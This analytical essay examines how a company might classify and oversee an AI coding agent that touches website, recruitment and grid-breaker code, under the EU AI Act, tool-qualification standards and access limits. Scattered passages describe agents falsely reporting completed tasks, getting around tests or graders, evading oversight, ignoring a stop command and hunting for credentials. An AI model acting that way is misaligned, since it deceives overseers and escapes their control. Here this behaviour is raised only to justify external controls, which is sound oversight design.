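This method avoids some of the delay of giving D the highest status of any program that uses it. The company can let the website adopt a new version of the library the same night and keep C on the old version until the substation and security tests are complete. Customers then get the apostrophe fix quickly without an untested change reaching the breakers. But this works only if C can't adopt new versions automatically.

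### Permissions that change from day to day

One objection to classifying installations is that their access changes so often that a tier may be out of date within hours. Feng and colleagues face this problem with their proposed "autonomy certificates", which would state the highest level at which an agent may operate. A certificate covers a particular combination of model, tools and environment, so adding a tool that can change a database could invalidate it. They suggest faster renewal for minor updates, but an engineer who changes tools every day would still have difficulty keeping a certificate current.

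The company can avoid much of this by classifying the installation by the most access it allows the agent, rather than the access the agent has today. It sets that maximum in the repository host and the cloud account. Engineers can then add and remove permissions below the maximum without a new assessment. The disadvantage is that an agent with little access on most days still gets the tier for the maximum.

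Software can also enforce a limit while the agent is working. Meta describes a session that starts with internet access but no sensitive data. The agent then irreversibly loses its ability to communicate externally before it opens any internal systems. Its permissions change within minutes, but it never has a complete path for an attack.

### Companies that classify themselves

The electricity company would choose its own tier and would benefit from a low one. Dayos wrote its own questions and decided what the answers meant. US agencies, too, have removed high-impact labels shortly before the extra duties took effect.

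Use-based classification has the same weakness, since the vendor makes the first assessment under the AI Act. But an inspector can check an agent's access more easily than its purpose, because the repository host's settings show whether the agent can merge code, while the vendor's intentions are open to argument.

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body, such as a government institute, a nonprofit or a company, assess an agent's autonomy level. The developer would submit the agent with evidence of its level, and the outside body would run its own tests. The agent would first attempt a set of tasks alone. If it reached the required success rate, it would be at level 5. If not, the testers would give it approvals, then advice and then more help, until it succeeded.

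This procedure could give a misleading result for a weak agent. Suppose a developer designs an agent to run unsupervised, and it often fails. Testers would give it a low autonomy level because it would need a lot of help to reach the required success rate. But customers would still run it unsupervised, and its frequent failures would make that more dangerous.

Error detection is the part of the ISO method most open to wishful thinking, because a company can always say it is highly confident in its tests. An inspector could check by planting known faults in a copy of the breaker software (mutation testing), without access to the vendor's model. If the tests catch 190 out of 200 faults, or 95%, the company can't credibly claim that they catch 99%. But planted faults tend to be simple, such as a missing minus sign, and tests that catch them may still miss a mistaken assumption about how the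 grid behaves.

### Agents that don't behave the same way twice

Tool qualification relies on repeatable behaviour. A compiler normally turns the same program into the same machine code, so a test from last month is still good evidence. A coding agent can produce two different fixes from the same request, and the vendor may replace its model even if the company using the agent changes nothing.

The company could collect statistical evidence instead, but it would need many trials. If an agent completes 300 realistic trial tasks without a dangerous fault, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval for its fault rate is still about 3/300, or 1%. At 20 changes per day, that could mean a dangerous fault every week. The company would also have to run new trials for each new model.

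This is a serious problem for an agent at TCL2 or TCL3, because those levels require evidence about the tool. It matters much less at TCL1, where the company relies on checking what the tool produced. The substation tests don't depend on whether the agent would write the same code tomorrow. DO-330 similarly does not require qualification if someone verifies the output. For the breaker software, the company is therefore likely to get further by improving its tests than by trying to prove the agent reliable.

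Tool standards also assume that errors are accidental. This holds for a compiler, but a coding agent might try to get around its tests. Feng and colleagues raise the possibility that a misaligned agent, one whose goals conflict with its user's, could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve riskier actions. The company can rely less on errors being accidental by keeping the tests, and the settings that enforce them, outside the agent's reach.

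### Harm to people's rights

A fault in Repository B's applicant ranking might remove every applicant over 50 from the shortlist. A strict reading of the ISO method still gives the agent TI1 and TCL1, the same as for the website, because the fault can't injure anyone. The rule of two doesn't address this risk either, because the agent could make the mistake without any attacker or untrustworthy input.

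The AEPD says that the rule covers only cybersecurity and that data protection requires further analysis. For example, an organisation also has to consider whether the agent's information is complete, current and free of bias where it could affect a decision about a person. Extra limits may apply to data about children or to special categories of data, such as health records. The AEPD adds that the same type of agent may need a data protection impact assessment for one kind of processing but not for another, which means the classification again depends partly on the purpose of the work.

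The company could extend the ISO method by asking whether the agent can introduce or miss an error that affects people's rights. B would then get TI2, and its confidence level would depend on how likely the company's checks are to catch such an error. For example, before each release, the company could run the old and new versions on the same invented applicants and see who moved up or down. This test would reveal a sudden drop for older applicants.

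Errors are harder to define in B than in C. Engineers can specify how quickly a breaker must open, but two recruiters may reasonably disagree about whether five years of experience should outweigh a degree. Comparing the two versions also can't show that the old ranking was fair. The company would need people who understand recruitment and discrimination law to set the test, and it couldn't identify them from the agent's list of permissions. Nannini and colleagues recommend an inventory that includes affected people, along with external actions, data flows and connected systems. For B, the affected people would be the applicants, who have no access to the repository and may never learn that an agent changed it.

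## The oversight each classification requires

Depending on the method, the electricity company's agent could be classified by whether it is high-risk, whether it runs on a model with systemic risk, how broad its access is, or what level of tool confidence it needs. Different people have work to do under each classification. The vendor and the model's developer must do some of it, and the company can't do it for them.

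The first four rows of this table come from EU law. The company would have to impose the other three on itself.

| Result | Who acts | What they check | When | Record they keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not high-risk | Vendor and company | Whether people know they are dealing with AI, and whether staff understand it | Before and during use | The vendor's reasons for the classification |
| High-risk: vendor's duties | Vendor | Risks, logging, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity | Before sale, and while the agent is on the market | Technical documentation and monitoring results |
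| High-risk: company's duties | People the company assigns | Whether the agent works as its instructions describe | Throughout use | Logs for at least six months, and incident reports |
| Model with systemic risk | Model's developer | Dangerous abilities, incidents and the model's security | Before and after release | Test results and incident reports |
| Broad access | Company | What the agent can reach, and its most consequential actions | Before granting access, and during use | Access list and approvals |
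| Low tool confidence level (TCL1) | Company's engineers | The agent's output, using independent tests | Before each release | Test results for each version |
| High tool confidence level (TCL3) | Company's engineers | The agent itself, unless they improve the tests | Before relying on it, and after each model change | Evidence that the agent is fit for the task |

### If the agent is not high-risk

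The agent is not high-risk on the narrow reading of its purpose, so the AI Act requires little oversight of it. The vendor has to make sure people know they are dealing with AI, but an engineer who starts a coding agent from a terminal already knows that.

The Act originally required both companies to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. The European Union softened this duty in July 2026, so the companies now have to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. An afternoon's training on how coding agents fail might be enough.

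The vendor should also write down why it chose this tier. *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, advises providers who conclude that a system in an Annex III area is not high-risk to document their reasons and be ready to share them with regulators. This vendor would argue that its agent falls outside Annex III, but an inspector who prefers the broad reading will still ask why.

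None of this would require anyone to test the breaker code or remove the database password from the library engineer's laptop. The company may still do both because of NIS2 or its own caution.

### If the agent is high-risk

On the broad reading, the vendor has much more to do from 2 December 2027. It has to look for risks throughout the agent's life, including those from foreseeable misuse, such as an engineer running the agent on a laptop that stores many old passwords. It also has to build in automatic logging and meet requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

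For cybersecurity, Nannini and colleagues conclude that the vendor must stop the agent from exceeding the rights of the user who gave it the task, enforce limits outside the model, and constrain open-ended abilities such as running arbitrary code. The last requirement is awkward for a coding agent because it tests its work by running code. The vendor could let the agent run code only on an isolated machine, as the website team does.

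*Regulating AI Agents* argues that accuracy, consistency and robustness are poor measures of how well an agent does its task. The apostrophe bug may have five good fixes, so an agent that chooses a different one each time would be inconsistent but still correct. An agent could also fix the bug perfectly but delete a useful log while doing so.

The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the electricity company's own duties. The company must follow the vendor's instructions, monitor the agent and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it has reason to think that the agent presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must tell the vendor and the authorities and suspend the agent's use.

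The company must keep the automatic agent logs it controls for at least six months. The website team deletes its machine after every task, so it would have to copy the logs elsewhere first. Six months may also be too short for code. If the agent introduces a fault in January that causes a blackout in September, the log that explains it could already be gone. The company would do better to keep each log for as long as the code is in use.

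It must also report serious incidents immediately, first to the vendor. Under the European Commission's definitions, these include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights. Indirect harm counts, so a fault in the agent's code could qualify if it causes harm months later. Disruption of critical infrastructure counts only if it is "serious and irreversible". An hour-long blackout might therefore not qualify on that ground, but it would if it caused a death.

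An inspector will want evidence that oversight happens. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that companies often point to an organisational chart, which doesn't show who can stop the system or when. The electricity company would need to record who the reviewer is, which decisions that person can make, what should prompt them to step in, and whom they contact if they can't solve the problem.

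### What the overseer must be able to do

The company can't oversee an agent that its vendor has made impossible to follow or stop. The European Commission's *Article 14* page therefore puts the first duty on the vendor, which must supply the system in such a way that the people overseeing it can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
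- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automated output
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it in a safe state

Oversight measures have to match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The permission mode doesn't affect the agent's tier, but it does affect which measures the agent needs. An agent that merges its own code overnight needs stronger safeguards than one that waits for an engineer.

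Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every action. Its strictest rule is for remote biometric identification, where two people normally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The vendor of a coding agent has to decide which actions need approval, based on its assessment of the risks.

### Overseeing hundreds of steps

A recruiter who oversees the applicant ranking can check one list against the CVs. The coding agent may take hundreds of steps to produce one pull request. If it produced 300 pull requests in a day and made 100 tool calls for each, someone who spent five seconds on every call would need almost 42 hours to check that day's work.

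Most overseers will therefore look mainly at the finished change and the agent's summary of it. The summary can be wrong. Nannini and colleagues cite a study in which agents reported completing tasks when the system's state showed that they hadn't. The finished change doesn't show what the agent did while making it, such as searching the laptop for another password.

A stop button can cause damage. If an engineer stops the agent halfway through moving customer records to a new database, some records will be in the old database, some will be in the new one, and a few may be in both. To make the stop safe, the vendor or the company would have to group the changes so that the database either completes a whole group or cancels it.

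Being aware of overreliance may not help much, since testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the clearly dangerous commands they saw.

Nannini and colleagues add that a model may learn to avoid oversight. Its training text contains many examples of people and organisations doing so, and later training may accidentally reward it for getting past a human or automated grader. This is another reason to keep the controls outside the model.

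They distinguish between reviewing actions afterwards, monitoring them as they happen, and monitoring the system continuously. Reviewing afterwards is enough for a typing error on the website, which an engineer can correct the next morning. But if an action is irreversible and leaves an unacceptable risk, such as putting an untested breaker limit into live use, someone has to be able to stop it before it happens.

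Waiting for approval doesn't have to stop all the agent's work. If the agent plans to change a breaker limit, update a manual to match and correct a spelling mistake elsewhere, the system can hold back the first two and let it continue with the third. Nannini and colleagues recommend tracing these dependencies so that companies don't weaken oversight to avoid delays. To do this, the system must detect which actions are connected, which is difficult when two programs share a library.

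Nannini and colleagues also cite a legal analysis by Fink, who warns that a human overseer can become a "liability sponge", blamed for failures they could not realistically have prevented. An engineer who has to approve 300 pull requests a day would be in that position.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers how authorities might check these arrangements, from simple checklists to expensive experiments. A checklist could confirm that the company has named a reviewer. To test whether the reviewer catches mistakes, the company could add 20 pull requests with known faults to the normal queue, while making sure that none can go live. If the reviewer catches six, the company learns that the other 14 got past review, which a checklist would not have shown.

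### If the model poses systemic risk

*Article 55*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the model's developer to test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report incidents, protect the model against attack, and secure the hardware it runs on.

The developer can follow the EU's voluntary code of practice to show that it complies. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that one of the code's commitments requires developers to assign responsibility within the company for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power.

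This work can make the model safer for every customer, but the developer doesn't know what the electricity company has let the agent reach.

Adapting the model doesn't normally give the agent's vendor these duties. Under Commission guidelines that Nannini and colleagues describe, a company that trains a model further becomes its provider only if it uses more than a third of the original compute. Training the model behind the vendor's standard agent took 6 × 10^25 operations, so the vendor could use up to 2 × 10^25 more without becoming the provider. That is twice the amount at which a new model is presumed risky. The guidelines aren't binding, so a court could choose a different limit.

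The code also gives little guidance on groups of agents. Gardhouse and Oueslati point out in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* that the code mentions risks that arise only when agents interact, but doesn't specify how to reduce them or whether the model's developer is responsible. If three agents each make a reasonable change to the login method and the changes don't work together, testing the model alone probably wouldn't have revealed the problem.

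### If the company classifies by access or tool confidence

Classifying by access leads most directly to changes in the installation. The company would start by requiring a second engineer to approve merges in D and taking the customer database password off the library engineer's laptop. Nannini and colleagues suggest authorising each use of a tool separately and giving an agent a credential only for the action it is about to take. A password that expires within minutes is much less useful to an attacker than one kept on a laptop for years.

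They also recommend logs that distinguish the agent's actions from the user's. Otherwise, when an agent works through an engineer's account, the history can look as if the engineer did everything.

The work that a tool confidence level (TCL) requires depends on the tests. At TCL1, the grid team keeps its substation test results with the code's version number. At TCL3, the team needs evidence about the agent itself and has to collect it again for each new model.

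### The missing technical standards

The Act's requirements are general. For example, the Act requires oversight to be effective but doesn't specify how quickly a stop button has to work. European technical standards are supposed to provide the detail. If a vendor follows a standard whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal, the authorities presume that the vendor meets the corresponding requirements.

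The first such standard, EN 18286:2026, covers quality management. The European Commission announced its publication in the Official Journal on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). Two days later, the European Parliament reported that the rest were still in development. These include the standards on risk management, human oversight, logging, accuracy and cybersecurity.

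The published standard is of limited use without the others. Nannini and colleagues explain that it requires a vendor to identify every applicable requirement and choose how to meet each one. A vendor can now organise that process but still has no European standard for checking whether one engineer can oversee a coding agent.

A certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard on managing AI, doesn't fill the gap. Nannini and colleagues note that the standard deals with risks to the organisation, whereas the Act deals with risks to other people. A faulty ranking system could harm hundreds of applicants without costing the electricity company anything.

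The Future Society, a think tank, concluded that the finished standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". *Regulating AI Agents*, a paper with two authors from the think tank, adds that industry's involvement in writing standards could weaken the limits on agents. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports a related concern about transparency, since outsiders can't easily judge industry's influence without seeing how the standards bodies work.

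Nannini and colleagues are less pessimistic. They expect the risk management standard to require vendors to consider a system's autonomy, and the cybersecurity standard to cover access to tools. But they worked from January 2026 drafts, most of which were confidential and open to change. They are more critical of ISO/IEC DIS 42105, a draft international guide to human oversight, which is written for a single system that presents separate outputs to a human reviewer. That describes the applicant ranking well, but not three agents working together on a login method.

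### The cost of reviewing pull requests

If a careful review takes 20 minutes, reviewing the agent's 300 pull requests would take 100 hours every working day. That would require 12.5 people, each reviewing for a full eight hours.

If 10% of the pull requests affect B, C or D and only those get the careful review, that review takes 10 hours a day. If 20 of those 30 changes are in the breaker software, the company could spend an hour on each of them and 20 minutes on each of the other 10. The total would be about 23 hours, still less than a quarter of the time needed to review everything.

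| Which pull requests get a careful review | Time for each | Hours per day |
|---|---|---|
| All 300 | 20 minutes | 100 |
| The 30 that affect B, C or D | 20 minutes | 10 |
| The same 30, with more time for C | 60 minutes for C, 20 for the others | 23.3 |

The 20 minutes and the 10% are assumptions. A one-line correction may take two minutes to review, while a change to the timing of several breakers could take a day. For a rough sense of scale, Stripe merges over 1,300 pull requests a week from its agents. Reviewing them at 20 minutes each would take about 433 hours a week, or 11 people working full time. A large payments company could afford that, but the calculation doesn't show how long Stripe's reviewers actually take.

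The repository host can automatically sort pull requests by the files they change. The company should add the deployment pipeline's settings to the group that gets careful review. Commands the agent runs directly never appear in a pull request, so the company still needs to limit what the agent can access.

Review can cost more than compliance with the Act. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, reports a European Commission estimate that certain high-risk systems each incur €23,850 to €40,400 in extra costs. If we also assume that an engineer's time costs €60 an hour, reviewing all 300 pull requests costs €6,000 a day. The company would spend the Commission's estimated amount on review in four to seven working days.

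A high-risk agent would need both the compliance work and the oversight, so the company couldn't choose the cheaper one. The vendor would do most of its compliance work once and could spread the cost over thousands of customers, while each customer would pay for its own reviewers every day.

### When a change requires a new assessment

If the agent is high-risk, the vendor has to assess it before selling it. The vendor will keep changing the agent after that, perhaps every week. The agent needs a new assessment after any "substantial modification", which Article 3(23) defines as a change that was not planned for in the initial assessment and that affects the agent's compliance or its intended purpose.

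If the vendor replaces the agent's model with a newer one, the change isn't substantial as long as the original assessment planned for it and set tests that the new model passes. If nobody planned for it and the new model sometimes keeps working after an engineer presses stop, the change is probably substantial, because the agent may no longer meet Article 14. An unplanned change to the stop button's colour wouldn't be substantial, because it wouldn't affect compliance.

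The agent's behaviour can also change without an update. Nannini and colleagues distinguish three cases:

- The agent adapts in ways the vendor expected and tested, for example by choosing among documented tools or using what it has read earlier in a session. This is not a substantial modification.
- The agent continues to learn after its release, so that its model changes. This may be a substantial modification if the vendor didn't assess it in advance.
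- The agent gradually develops behaviour that nobody planned, perhaps because it has built up a memory over many sessions or found a new way to combine its tools. This is the hardest case, because there may be no single moment at which the agent changed.

EU product law handles gradual change poorly. According to Nannini and colleagues, a software update creates a new product under the Commission's general guide to product rules if the update unexpectedly changes the product's function or performance, it increases the risk or changes the nature of the risk, and the modified product then goes on the market or into service. This test works well for a new version of a thermostat's software, but not for an agent that has collected six months of notes about a company's repositories, because the agent never goes on the market a second time.

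### Whether agents that drift can comply

Nannini and colleagues conclude from this that high-risk agents with untraceable drift "cannot currently satisfy the essential requirements of the AI Act". Drift is a gradual change in how a system behaves. A vendor that can't detect drift can't show that the agent still behaves as it did when assessed, tell the overseer what the agent's limits are, or know when the agent needs a new assessment.

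The argument is convincing, but it applies only to high-risk agents, and a coding agent isn't high-risk on the narrow reading. It also doesn't describe current law, because the July amendments postponed the requirements, which Nannini and colleagues had called already binding in April 2026.

Much of a coding agent's drift should also be traceable. Its model normally stays the same between updates, and its memory and instructions are often ordinary files, so the company can save a dated copy of each. Nannini and colleagues recommend such snapshots, continuous monitoring, and a limit beyond which the vendor has to reassess the agent. They also cite a study that measured drift in groups of agents. It found that the decline was uneven and that current monitoring tools aren't designed to detect it.

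It is harder to separate drift from chance. Suppose the agent normally edits files outside its task in 5% of pull requests, which is 15 out of 300 a day. If the pull requests are independent, the standard deviation is

√(300 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 3.8

The daily count will therefore usually be between about 7 and 23. If the true rate rises to 6%, the average becomes 18 a day, and nobody would notice the change from one day's count. Over 20 working days, however, the company would expect 300 such edits at the old rate, with a standard deviation of about 17. At the new rate it would expect 360, which is more than three standard deviations higher, so the change would be clear.

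This works for common behaviour. If the agent tries to get around a control once in 10,000 pull requests, the company would see one case about every 33 working days and could take years to tell whether the rate had doubled. For rare and dangerous behaviour, the company would have to rely on limits that work even if the agent has changed.

Nannini and colleagues may also demand more than the Act does. They argue that a vendor can meet the requirements only with a system that sends every proposed action to the right level of oversight and records the result. Article 14 requires measures that are "appropriate and proportionate", and an inspector could accept less than such a system for an agent that can only propose changes.

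### When to classify again

A substantial modification matters only for an agent that is already high-risk. Other events, such as an engineer adding a password to a laptop, can make a classification wrong without changing the agent. Five kinds of event should make the company review its classification, though they don't affect every method.

| Event | Use-based tier | Capability-based tier | Access-based tier | Tool confidence level |
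|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model version | Same, unless the vendor changes its purpose | May change | Usually the same | May change if it relied on evidence about the old model |
| New repository or credential | Same | Same | May rise | May rise if the agent can now affect safety |
| Changed permission mode | Same | Same | May change | May change if human approval was one of the checks |
| New use for the output | Usually the same for the agent | Same | May rise | May rise |
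| Incident | Same, unless it reveals a different purpose | May change | May rise if the access list was wrong | May rise if the tests missed the fault |

A new use for the output is the easiest to overlook, because another program can adopt the login library without any change to the agent, its model or its permissions. That program might be the one that cuts off customers who haven't paid. The company could have its build tools report every new program that adopts the library, and ask the library's maintainers to check whether the existing tests are still enough.

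The vendor may switch to a new model without warning. The company can ask for notice in its contract, or stay on one version until it has repeated its trials on the new one. Staying on an old version for long is also risky, because the new one may follow instructions better or fix a security problem.

Incidents should include near misses, such as a dangerous change to C that the substation tests catch before it harms the grid. If the tests catch five such changes in a week after months without any, the company should find out why before relying on the tests to catch the next one.

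The company has already assessed any access below the maximum it set, so it doesn't need a full review for every event. But an annual review alone would be far too slow for access that changes in minutes.

### Putting the agent in the wrong tier

Suppose the company puts the library engineer's agent in the lowest tier because it only maintains a login library. Nobody then considers the customer database password on the laptop, and the agent keeps merging its own changes into code that the website, the applicant ranking and the breakers all use. The mistake does no harm until something goes wrong, so the company may take the lack of harm as a sign that the tier was right.

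Putting every installation in the top tier can leave the breakers with less protection, because reviewers have less time for each change. If the company has two reviewers with eight hours each, they can spend about three minutes on each pull request if they have to approve all 300, or 32 minutes on each if they review only the 30 that affect B, C or D. When they review all 300, they spend most of their time on changes such as a new photograph on the home page, and have only about three minutes to catch a missing minus sign in the breaker software.

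The two mistakes also harm different people. The company immediately notices the higher salary costs and later releases that come from excessive review, but much of the harm from too little review falls on others, such as a household without power or an applicant who never gets an interview. A company that chooses its own tier therefore has more reason to correct one that is too high than one that is too low.
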